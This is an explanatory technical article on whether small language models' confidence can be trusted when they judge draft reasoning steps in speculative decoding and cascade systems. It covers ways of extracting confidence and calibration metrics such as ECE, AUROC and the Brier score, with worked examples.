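# Calibration of small language models on narrow verification judgements: when a draft model's confidence can be trusted

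## What a narrow verification judgement is, and why a small model is asked to make it

Large language models write better answers than small ones, but they are slower and cost more to run. Engineers therefore often pair the two and give the small model the work it can do reliably. One candidate is checking, in which the small model reads existing text and answers a question about it that has only a few possible answers, usually yes or no. This answer is called a verification judgement, and it comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the answer is right. The system keeps the answer if the confidence is high and otherwise lets a larger model decide. "Small" is a relative term. Most of the research concerns models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and some concerns a laboratory's cheapest commercial model.

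### Two steps of a solution

A coat costs 150 euros. A shop takes 20% off, and then another 10% off the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The target model, which is the large model whose quality the system has to match, writes this step:

> The two discounts multiply, so the customer pays 0.72 of 150, which is 108.

The draft model, a small model that proposes text on the target's behalf, has already written its own:

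> After the first discount the coat costs 120. Ten per cent of that is 12, which leaves 108.

The two steps share hardly any words and take different routes, yet the rest of the solution could continue from either. Now suppose the draft model had written this:

> The two discounts add up, so the customer pays 0.7 of 150, which is 105.

That is the target's sentence almost word for word, with the wrong price at the end. The right answer is yes for the first pair and no for the second, and a program that counted shared words would get both wrong. Two texts are semantically equivalent if they have the same meaning for the purpose at hand, whatever their wording. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026), which describes a system built around this judgement, suggests one way to make the definition exact, by calling two steps equivalent if the probabilities of everything the model might write afterwards are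 about the same whichever step is in the text. Calculating that for every pair would use up the time the system is meant to save, so in practice a model reads both steps and gives a verdict. Some pairs are still unclear. If the target's step ended "before the delivery charge" and the draft's did not, the right answer would depend on whether a later step accounts for the charge.

Checking a draft step against the target model's own version can save time because the target can write several steps at once. In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the draft model quickly writes several steps in a row. The target model then writes its own versions of them in parallel, each continuing from the draft's earlier steps. If the draft's first step passes, the target's second step is already there to compare with the draft's second, and so on until a pair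 fails. Three steps then take little longer than one, but the method saves time only if drafts often pass. With a draft model of 1.5 billion parameters and a target of 32 billion, 63% passed on grade-school mathematics and 35% on graduate-level science questions. Fu and colleagues used a separate model of 7 billion parameters to judge each pair. Liu and He use the draft model itself, and send its doubtful cases to the target.

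### Speculative decoding and cascades

Both designs derive from an older technique that compares tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Each token normally requires a full run of the model, even if the token is trivial. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) illustrates this waste with the sentence "The square root of 7 is 2.646". A model can copy the 7 from the question, but it needs knowledge or calculation to produce 2.646. A small model can guess easy tokens like the 7.

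In speculative decoding, the draft model proposes several tokens and the target model checks them all in a single parallel pass. The target model keeps the tokens before the first one that fails and replaces that one, then the cycle repeats. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum et al., 2025) sets out the rule for accepting a token. A token always passes if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it passes with a chance equal to the target model's probability divided by the draft model's. Together with a matching rule for drawing replacements, this guarantees that the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had worked alone. Leviathan and colleagues report that a draft model with 60 million parameters made a translation model with 11 billion about three times faster, and Google uses the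 technique for the AI summaries in its search engine.

The guarantee ties the draft to the target's wording, so a correct draft can be rejected for being worded differently. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) gives the example of a small and a large model that both answer the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" correctly, but the small one begins with "Buzz" and the large one with "Edwin". A plain matching rule rejects the first token and therefore the whole draft. Comparing steps by meaning avoids this but gives up the guarantee, because it replaces a comparison of probabilities with a judgement that can be wrong.

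In a cascade, the small model handles each case first, and its answer stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. In the Aldrin example, the small model's answer would go straight to the user. If confidence falls below the threshold, the case goes to the larger model, which is called escalation. A cascade's output doesn't have to match the large model's, and this can be an advantage. Narasimhan and colleagues found cascades that outperformed their own large model because the small model was better on some inputs.

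How much we need to trust a small model depends on whether another model checks its answers. In speculative decoding, the target model checks every guess, so a bad guess wastes a little time but never reaches the output. A cascade accepts the small model's confident answers without further checks. ConfSpec drafts as in speculative decoding but uses a cascade for verification, so a confident mistake in verification is not corrected.

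### Judging and writing

Liu and He argue that a small model can be expected to judge a step it could not reliably have written, because judging is a smaller task. The model judges a step by choosing once between two answers, whereas to write one it has to pick token after token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, make the same argument about factual knowledge and compare it to the human difference between recalling a name and recognising it on a list. To test it, they trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. During training, they asked each model to produce the missing answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. In every model family, the ability to judge answers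 came before the ability to produce them. For part of training, models judged well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers.

Checking a solution can also take fewer tokens than writing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 181 mathematics problems, having it either solve them or check solutions from a model with 4 billion parameters. The success rate was the same, but checking took 193 tokens per problem and solving took 483. Because the checker was the larger model, the result doesn't show whether a small model can check solutions.

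The asymmetry is not fully dependable. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that most people believe checking a proof is easier than finding one, but the general question is formally open (it is a form of the P versus NP problem). The difficulty of a judgement also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a draft answer of 105 where the target model gives 108 is closer to the harder case. After training on a changed fact, their models produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted the old one as well.

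The most serious warning comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in solutions that three leading models had written to olympiad problems, and 29 models then tried to reproduce the marks. The three models that wrote the solutions were better at checking their own steps than at writing them, though a checker can match the writer's accuracy just by marking every step correct. The weaker models marked nearly all steps correct, and one with 7 billion parameters scored 49% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Pandit and colleagues suspect that a checker needs some minimum ability to solve the problems itself.

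An equivalence judgement is easier in one respect than the olympiad checkers' task, because they had no reference step to compare each step with. In the coat example the judge is given the target's step, so it can reject the false draft because 105 is not 108, even if it can't combine discounts correctly. It is harder to say how much a reference helps when the steps contain an argument and no figure.

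### What it would mean to trust the confidence

A weather forecaster who predicts "rain" or "dry" every evening and gives a confidence level is well calibrated if forecasts made with 90% confidence come true nine times in ten, those made with 60% confidence six times in ten, and so on. If only seven in ten of the 90% forecasts come true, the forecaster is overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and leading models on computer tasks, measures overconfidence as the average gap between predicted confidence and actual success.

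Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is the degree to which right calls get higher confidence than wrong ones. A forecaster who is right on 80% of days and says "80% sure" every evening is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because her confidence is the same whether she turns out to be right or wrong. Another forecaster might say 99% before every call that comes true and 95% before every call that fails. He is badly overconfident on the failures, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can separate his right calls from his wrong ones perfectly.

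Suppose a newspaper prints only the forecasts made with at least 90% confidence. Selective accuracy is the share of printed forecasts that come true, and coverage is the share of all forecasts that get printed. The paper would never print the first forecaster, but it would print the second every day, including the wrong forecasts, until the editor raised the threshold to 97%.

A cascade must decide which cases to escalate from a small model to a large one. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) consider a small model that costs a fifth as much to run as the large one. If the system escalates everything, it is as accurate as the large model but costs 1.2 times as much, because every case runs through both models. If it escalates nothing, it costs 0.2 times as much and is only as accurate as the small model. Escalation works best when it covers only the cases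 the small model got wrong, and adds cost without improving accuracy when it covers only those it got right. Better discrimination moves a system from the worst arrangement towards the best. Calibration lets an engineer interpret a confidence threshold of 0.9 as a limit on the expected error rate, without having to find out by trial what 0.9 means for that particular model.

### The disputed claim

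Liu and He state that in checking steps "small models remain surprisingly well-calibrated within their competence range", which they present as contrary to common belief. Considerable evidence supports the common belief. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models have this problem too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average stated confidence was 88%, and models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning, although confidence and accuracy rose together.

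These findings concern models that answer questions and then rate their own answers in words, which is quite different from judging whether two given steps agree. Results on small models are also mixed. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) gave medical exam questions to a model of 3 billion parameters, which got only about a fifth of them right. Yet its checks on its own answers separated right from wrong slightly better than GPT-4.1's did. Its best score was 0.74, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kapikiran and colleagues call this measure "Calibration-AUC", but it measures discrimination, so a model could score well on it even if all its confidence figures were far too high.

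The term "well calibrated" is also used loosely in the dispute. Liu and He explain it as meaning that a decision made with high confidence is usually correct, which describes selective accuracy. A model that is right on 85% of the decisions it is 97% sure of would fit that description and still be overconfident. Their claim and the common belief may therefore both be true, and whether a small model offers calibration, discrimination or selective accuracy on narrow questions has to be settled separately for each.

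The answer matters because the system acts on these decisions without anyone seeing them, and the two kinds of error do unequal damage. A false rejection only loses time, because the target model then supplies the step itself. A false acceptance puts the wrong price of 105 into the solution, and later steps build on it. Liu and He add that the target model sometimes recovers from such an error but the draft model usually does not, so its next drafts fail too and the speed gain shrinks. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of careless acceptance on problems from a hard mathematics competition. The target model alone scored 70.8%. When the system accepted 40% of draft steps at random, the score dropped to 59.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the system accepted 47% of draft steps and scored 69.2%.

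Long solutions magnify small differences in reliability. If a solution contains thirty accepted steps and each acceptance has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all thirty are right is about 74%. At 95% it is about 21%. So if a model reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, a solution of this length will usually contain at least one error, even though the reported confidence implies a 74% chance that it has none.

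## How a confidence figure is obtained from a small model

A small model gives its verdict on two steps as a single word, so the confidence figure has to be obtained separately. An engineer can look up the probability the model gave to that word, ask the model to write down how sure it is, or run the model several times and count how often the verdict stays the same. These methods can give very different numbers for the same model and question, so a claim that a model is well calibrated means little without the name of the method.

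### The probability of the answer token

Before producing a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum turns the scores into probabilities. If a prompt sets out two steps, asks whether they mean the same and ends with "Answer:", the scores for the next token give both the verdict and its margin over the alternatives, so the confidence can be obtained without running the model again.

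Spelling complicates this a little. A vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes", "YES" and the same words with a space in front, and the probability of a yes spreads over all of them. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions were true or false, and pooled the spellings before comparing the two sides. With Yes and No as the answers, the calculation is:

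```
L(Yes) = ln(sum of e^logit over the spellings of Yes)
L(No)  = ln(sum of e^logit over the spellings of No)
z      = L(Yes) − L(No)
c      = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here z is the log-odds of Yes, which is zero when Yes and No are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. The last line, the logistic function, converts z into a probability c. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2.2 gives 0.90 and a z of 4.6 gives 0.99. If c is below 0.5, the verdict is No, with confidence 1 − c.

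In the first pair of steps about the coat, the right answer is yes. Suppose the model gives logits of 4.0 to "Yes", 2.0 to "yes", 1.5 to "No" and 0.5 to "no". The exponentials of these logits sum to 54.6 + 7.4 = 62.0 for the Yes side and 4.5 + 1.6 = 6.1 for the No side. The logarithms of the two sums are 4.127 and 1.813, so z is 2.314 and c is 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept the draft step.

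The formula uses only the probabilities of Yes and No tokens. Suppose the model was about to write "Both steps give 108", with 90% of the probability on "Both" and other non-verdict openings, 9.1% on Yes and 0.9% on No. The formula still gives 0.91, which doesn't show that the model was not about to give a verdict. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, checked how much this matters in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0 to 1) once from the raw probability of the chosen label and once after dividing that probability by the total for all valid labels. Across 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, the two versions differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 without an inconsistency in their scoring. In the worst case, a sentiment task with a reworded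 answer-format instruction, the error was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 after the division.

Dividing by the total probability on Yes and No, as Phalod's formula does, is therefore usually the better choice, and Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend it for comparing results. But the resulting figure doesn't show how large that total was, so an engineer can record the total separately and treat a verdict with suspicion when it is small.

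Factors unrelated to the two steps also affect the log-odds. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some Yes and others No. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where Yes was right and its accuracy on questions where No was right, so a model that always answered Yes would score zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance.

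Such a leaning acts roughly like a constant added to z. With a constant of 1.5, a pair of steps that should have got 0.5 gets 0.82, and a pair that should have got 0.27 gets 0.62, which turns a No into a Yes. The constant can be estimated and subtracted, but a system that uses the raw figure from a Yes-leaning model will make more false acceptances than its threshold suggests. The leaning may instead be towards No. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Hasan and colleagues, found that language models lean towards No in English. The paper also explains that a question should not begin with "don't you agree", because a yes to it can mean either agreement or disagreement.

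Small changes in wording also matter. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that had the same meaning but phrased a negation differently. When Phalod changed only the opening sentence of the checking prompt, the AUROC of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.548 to 0.620 on one set of questions. AUROC measures discrimination, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction from beside the text to the front of the prompt, all five models lost between 6 and 47 points of accuracy on tasks with a single short text. On a task with pairs of sentences, which is closer to comparing two steps, only two of the five models clearly lost accuracy. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for a later version of it.

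A verdict that is a single token from a fixed pair avoids the problems of scoring longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.36, and a good long answer can score lower than a bad short one. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that cascades which rely on this product escalate long answers regardless of quality. Averaging per token overcorrects, and the cascade then escalates short answers. An average can also hide low confidence in the one word that decides whether the answer is right.

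If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the text above "Answer:" may largely determine that verdict. The answer token then gets a high probability because it follows from the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that answer tokens can be very likely after a wrong chain of steps. A probability of 0.99 on an immediate Yes is therefore a different measurement from 0.99 on a Yes that follows a paragraph of reasoning, even though the formula is the same.

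### A number the model writes down

Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, so the obvious substitute is to ask the model to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. This adds a few tokens to each judgement. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) puts the cost at 1.7 times that of the label alone.

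When a model writes its confidence as a number, it tends to use only a few values. The 32-billion-parameter model that Merdjanovska and colleagues tested on a set of film reviews used eight, and more than half of its confidence figures were exactly 95. That leaves few places to put a threshold. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because no threshold existed in between. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found the same clustering in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the three most common values making up between 78% and 92% of each model's confidence figures. Gemini wrote 100 on more than two thirds of the questions and was right on 79% of those. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the figures still clustered near the top, so they seem to depend a good deal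 on which numbers a model habitually writes.

A coarser scale helps a little. Every model that Dai and Wang tried separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead obtained finer scores by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model writes 95 but assigned the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the expected value is 92. This produced hundreds of distinct values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews now meant setting aside only 28.1% of them. However, the method requires token probabilities, and models are usually asked for a number because those are unavailable.

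A small model may fail to give a confidence figure when asked for one. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, and with one wording of a sentiment task, a 7-billion-parameter model gave a readable number in 0.2% of cases. On a hard multiple-choice test, the numbers their models did give exceeded the token probability for the same questions by 25 to 60 points on average, and exceeded accuracy by even more.

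Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, to find out why stated confidence differs so much from accuracy. They had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and measured how often the answers were right. Then they searched for a linear direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers, that predicted this success rate. In one model, such a direction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second search found a direction that predicted the confidence the model would state. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

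Adding the second direction to the activations raised one model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65 to 99, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23, although the model was told not to solve anything. When the model was asked for a solution and a rating in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposing ways, with a similarity as low as −0.63, compared with at most +0.26 when it was asked for a rating alone. An engineer who wants a stated number is therefore probably safer asking for it separately from the solution.

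Miao and Ungar conclude that the information exists inside the model but the model fails to state it. The first claim needs a caveat, because they used labelled results to find the accuracy direction, and it may largely track how hard a question looks, since they read it before the model began to answer. Even so, they used the direction to set a target for each question and pushed the stated number towards it, which cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from between 15 and 36 points to between 3 and 11. An engineer with access to the model's internals could instead use the predicted accuracy directly as the confidence. The study did not test models on comparing two given steps, so we don't know whether the gap between internal information and stated confidence is as wide on that task.

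### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The share of runs that give the same answer can serve as a confidence figure. If the answers are free text, a program must first group those with the same meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples are spread across these groups. It is the sum of −q × log₂ q over all groups, in bits, where q is the share of samples in each group.

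Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example in which a model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three answers have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five different answers. Five identical answers would give an entropy of 0.

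Using semantic entropy for equivalence judgements is somewhat circular, because grouping free-text answers by meaning is itself an equivalence judgement, which a second model has to make. With fixed labels, the grouping is trivial and semantic entropy only measures how the votes split. Five votes on a yes-or-no question can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits and only two possible thresholds.

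The votes also add little to the answer token's probability. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.91 and answers at once, each sample has a 91% chance of being Yes. All five samples will be Yes about 62% of the time, which gives a confidence figure of 100%. More samples bring the share closer to 0.91, but a single run gives that number exactly. Merdjanovska and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.573 from four samples, using four times the computation needed for the label.

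Sampling adds little even for short factual answers, where the same answer can be worded in different ways and grouping by meaning can matter. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the first meaningful token of the answer. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.820. Ten further samples, grouped by meaning, gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first token alone.

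Repeated samples from one model share its errors, while answers from different models may not. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) describes a system based on this idea. Several small models each answer once, a program scores how similar the answers are in meaning, and the system escalates to a model with 70 billion parameters when the similarity is low. With 40% of the computation the large model would use alone, the cascade scored 84.3% on a reading test, compared with 82.7% for the large model, and matched it on translation from French. Even a clearly worse model can help, since in a simple pair of models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, the smaller model's disagreement was a better reason to escalate than the larger model's own token probabilities.

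The method did worst on trivia questions with answers of one to three tokens, where the cascade scored 75.0% at the same budget and a single small model with token confidence scored 77.6%. Soiffer and colleagues attribute this to frequent disagreements that carried no information. A yes-or-no verdict is even shorter, and models can also agree on it by chance. Two models that guess at random agree half the time, and two that both lean towards Yes agree more often than that.

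### A study in which token confidence seemed to fail

Mudgal makes the strongest claim against token probabilities in small models, having compared seven ways of running models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. The first takes the model's answer as given. Three stop the answer early if the model's confidence looks high, measured by token entropy, the highest probability at each position, or the gap between the top two probabilities. A fifth sends questions with high token entropy to a larger model. The last two use semantic entropy from five samples, one to stop early and the other to send questions to the larger model. Mudgal tested these methods with seven pairs of small and larger models on five sets of questions, for 35 combinations.

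In 32 of the 35 combinations, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, roughly the entropy of a token with a probability of 99.9%. Right and wrong answers looked alike on this measure, and Mudgal concluded that token confidence doesn't work at this size. Escalating on semantic entropy did better and was the best of the seven methods in 13 combinations, while the small model alone was best in 11. The largest gain was 50 points, when a 360-million-parameter model went from 15% to 65% on science questions by passing some of them to a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

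It is unclear how much of the gains came from choosing the right questions to escalate and how much from using a better model, because none of the seven methods sends every question, or a random share of them, to the larger model. In the pair with the 50-point gain, the system escalated 80% of the questions on one of the other tests. The average gain was 22 points with a strong larger model from another family and about 7 with a larger model from the same family, which also suggests that much of the gain came from using a better model.

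The samples were also small, with 20 to 50 questions per combination and 15 more to set the threshold. The same 360-million-parameter model, run on its own, scored 70% on a pronoun test in one pairing and 40% in the other. Another model scored 0% on that test with every method. Random guessing would get about half right because each question has two choices, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise the answers.

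The headline finding conflicts with Mudgal's example. The model answered D, A, B, D and C in five runs, yet Mudgal reports an entropy of 0.000 bits for its answer D. If D really had a probability above 0.999, the chance of three other letters in five draws would be about one in a hundred million. Mudgal's settings would have ruled those letters out entirely, because they kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and D alone would have exceeded that. The near-zero entropy therefore probably doesn't measure the choice between A, B, C and D. More likely, the model wrote something before the letter that differed from run to run and determined the letter each time. Mudgal describes the outputs as only a few tokens long, but also reports 30 to 120 tokens per question for this pair of models. Averaging over a long output can't fully explain the figure, because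 a letter entropy of 1.9 bits spread over the maximum of 128 tokens would still leave 0.015 bits.

So the study does not show that the probability of an immediate Yes or No is useless in a small model. Phalod got an AUROC of about 0.77 from that signal alone, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of science questions that Mudgal also used. However, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored barely above chance.

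Mudgal's observation about Gemma3-1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, does hold up as a warning about sampling. The model gave the same answer nearly every time, even when it was wrong, so its semantic entropy stayed close to zero and did not trigger escalation.

### Which signal suits a one-word verdict

Two of the studies compared all three kinds of signal on the same questions, and they disagree about the order:

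| Signal | Merdjanovska and colleagues: class labels, 32 billion parameters | Gabriel and Wang: short factual answers, 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | AUROC 0.623 | AUROC 0.820 |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.700 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.573 (four samples) | 0.793 (ten samples) |

For a draft model that checks steps, the probability of the answer token is the natural first choice. The model produces it along with the verdict, and it can take any value between 0 and 1, so a threshold can be set anywhere in that range. When the model answers immediately with one word, repeated sampling only estimates this same probability. The draft model usually runs on the engineer's own hardware, where the probabilities are available. The method's weaknesses are a bias towards one answer and sensitivity to the prompt, both of which are easy to check for with a few hundred labelled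 pairs.

In the first column of the table, however, the stated number ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the token probability did, so this isn't settled. Combining the stated number with the probabilities of its digits did better still, at 0.670. That model was larger than most draft models, and some of the tests had it sort texts into as many as ten or so topics, so it isn't clear that the methods would rank in the same order for a yes-or-no judgement. The case for using the answer token is even weaker when a judge has to reason before it answers. Several runs with fresh reasoning, or a second model, could reveal uncertainty that the final token's probability doesn't show.

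No confidence signal can detect an error that the model makes confidently and every time. Gabriel and Wang warn that their measure will miss confident falsehoods, and sampling can miss them too, as it did with Gemma3-1B. The only way to find out how common these errors are is to check high-confidence verdicts against reference labels supplied by people or a larger model.

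## How calibration is measured on yes-or-no judgements

Suppose an engineer has 100 verdicts from a draft model, each with a confidence and a reference label that shows whether the verdict was right. The model is perfectly calibrated if this holds for every confidence c that it gives:

```
P(verdict is right | confidence = c) = c
```

No one can test this value by value, because a confidence such as 0.9134 may occur only once. The usual method is to put verdicts with similar confidence into groups, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right verdicts. Here there are three bins:

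| Verdicts | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the verdicts gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

```
ECE = 0.60 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.00 = 0.092
```

The model got 78 of the 100 right with an average confidence of 87%, so it is overconfident by nine points. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.9 and expected at most 10% errors would get 15%. The confidence is still useful for routing. The 60 verdicts above 0.9 are right 85% of the time and the other 40 only 67.5% of the time, so escalating those 40 would send the larger model the cases the small model gets wrong about twice as often.

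### Calibration without discrimination

A model that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.78 and is right 78 times out of 100 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence can't be used for routing, because it is the same for every verdict. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this case as a reason to report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

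According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), all earlier calibration measures, including ECE, reward a forecaster who ignores the individual case and always states the overall success rate. A forecaster who honestly gives each case its own probability tends to get a higher calibration error, because chance deviations show up in many small groups instead of averaging out in one large group.

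Real models come close to the second model. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.495 for one version of an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence on trivia questions. Shen found that a 12-billion-parameter model got 89.2% of science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509.

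### Ranking and routing

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong verdict are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. The first model has 78 right and 22 wrong verdicts, which make 1,716 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 771 pairs and ties in 639, so the AUROC is (771 + 319.5) / 1,716, or 0.64. It is this low mainly because nine wrong verdicts have a confidence of 0.97, which no right verdict exceeds.

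AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Shen proved that a correction that preserves this order and creates no ties leaves AUROC unchanged. If an engineer lowered the first model's confidence figures from 0.97 to 0.85 and from 0.80 to 0.72, the model's ECE would fall to zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.64. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of signals inside models that judge reasoning, leaves out calibration measures because its scores are meant only for ranking.

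A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the error rate among the kept verdicts) against coverage for every possible threshold. The first model's curve has three points: error rates of 15% at 60% coverage, 18.8% at 85% and 22% at full coverage. The area under the curve is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gives an example of the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. It tested whether Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, could judge if a document supported a claim, using 495 claims labelled by people. When all verdicts were kept, 15.9% of the Yes verdicts were wrong. Keeping only the most confident 69.1% of all verdicts reduced this to 11.9%, and keeping 35.2% reduced it to 2.9%.

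### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.97, the squared difference is 0.0009 if the verdict is right and 0.94 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score the most.

In a bin where every verdict has confidence p and a share q of them are right, the average squared difference is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts from this to derive a well-known split of the Brier score into three parts. With w for a bin's share of all verdicts and a for overall accuracy, the first model gets:

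```
reliability = sum of w × (p − q)²  = 0.0102
resolution  = sum of w × (q − a)²  = 0.0087
uncertainty = a × (1 − a)          = 0.1716

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.1731
```

Reliability is a squared calibration error and should be low. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins and should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy.

The model that always gives 0.78 has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1716. This is slightly better than the first model's score, even though only the first model's confidence can be used for routing. If that confidence were corrected, the first model would have the better score, at 0.1629.

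| Measure | What it measures | First model | Always 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.092 | 0 |
| AUROC | How often a right verdict outranks a wrong one | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Error rate averaged over all levels of coverage | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.173 | 0.172 |

The split has two weaknesses. First, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a model that is most often right when it is least confident can still score well on it. Such a model would have a low AUROC. Second, the three parts add up exactly only if all verdicts in a bin have the same confidence. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied the split to confidence that models stated in words, the sum was off by 0.003 to 0.006.

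A Brier score also needs a fair baseline. Jev's score was 0.153 (do Rosario and Atef), against 0.250 for a forecast that always gives one half. But Jev was right on 79.8% of the claims, and giving every one of its verdicts a confidence of 0.798 would have scored 0.161. Jev's accuracy therefore accounts for most of the improvement over 0.250, and its confidence values add little.

### How bins and sample size distort ECE

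Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose 40 verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and 34 of them are right, while another 40 have a confidence of 0.85 and 38 are right. In separate bins, each group is off by ten percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. In a shared bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 90% and the ECE is zero.

Narrow bins may hold few verdicts, and ECE can then show calibration error where there is none. If ten verdicts each have an 80% chance of being right, the share that is right will differ from 80% by about ten points on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. With 1,000 verdicts in the bin, the average deviation is only about one point. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that its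 ECE was systematically large when measured on samples of 200 with the customary 15 bins of equal width.

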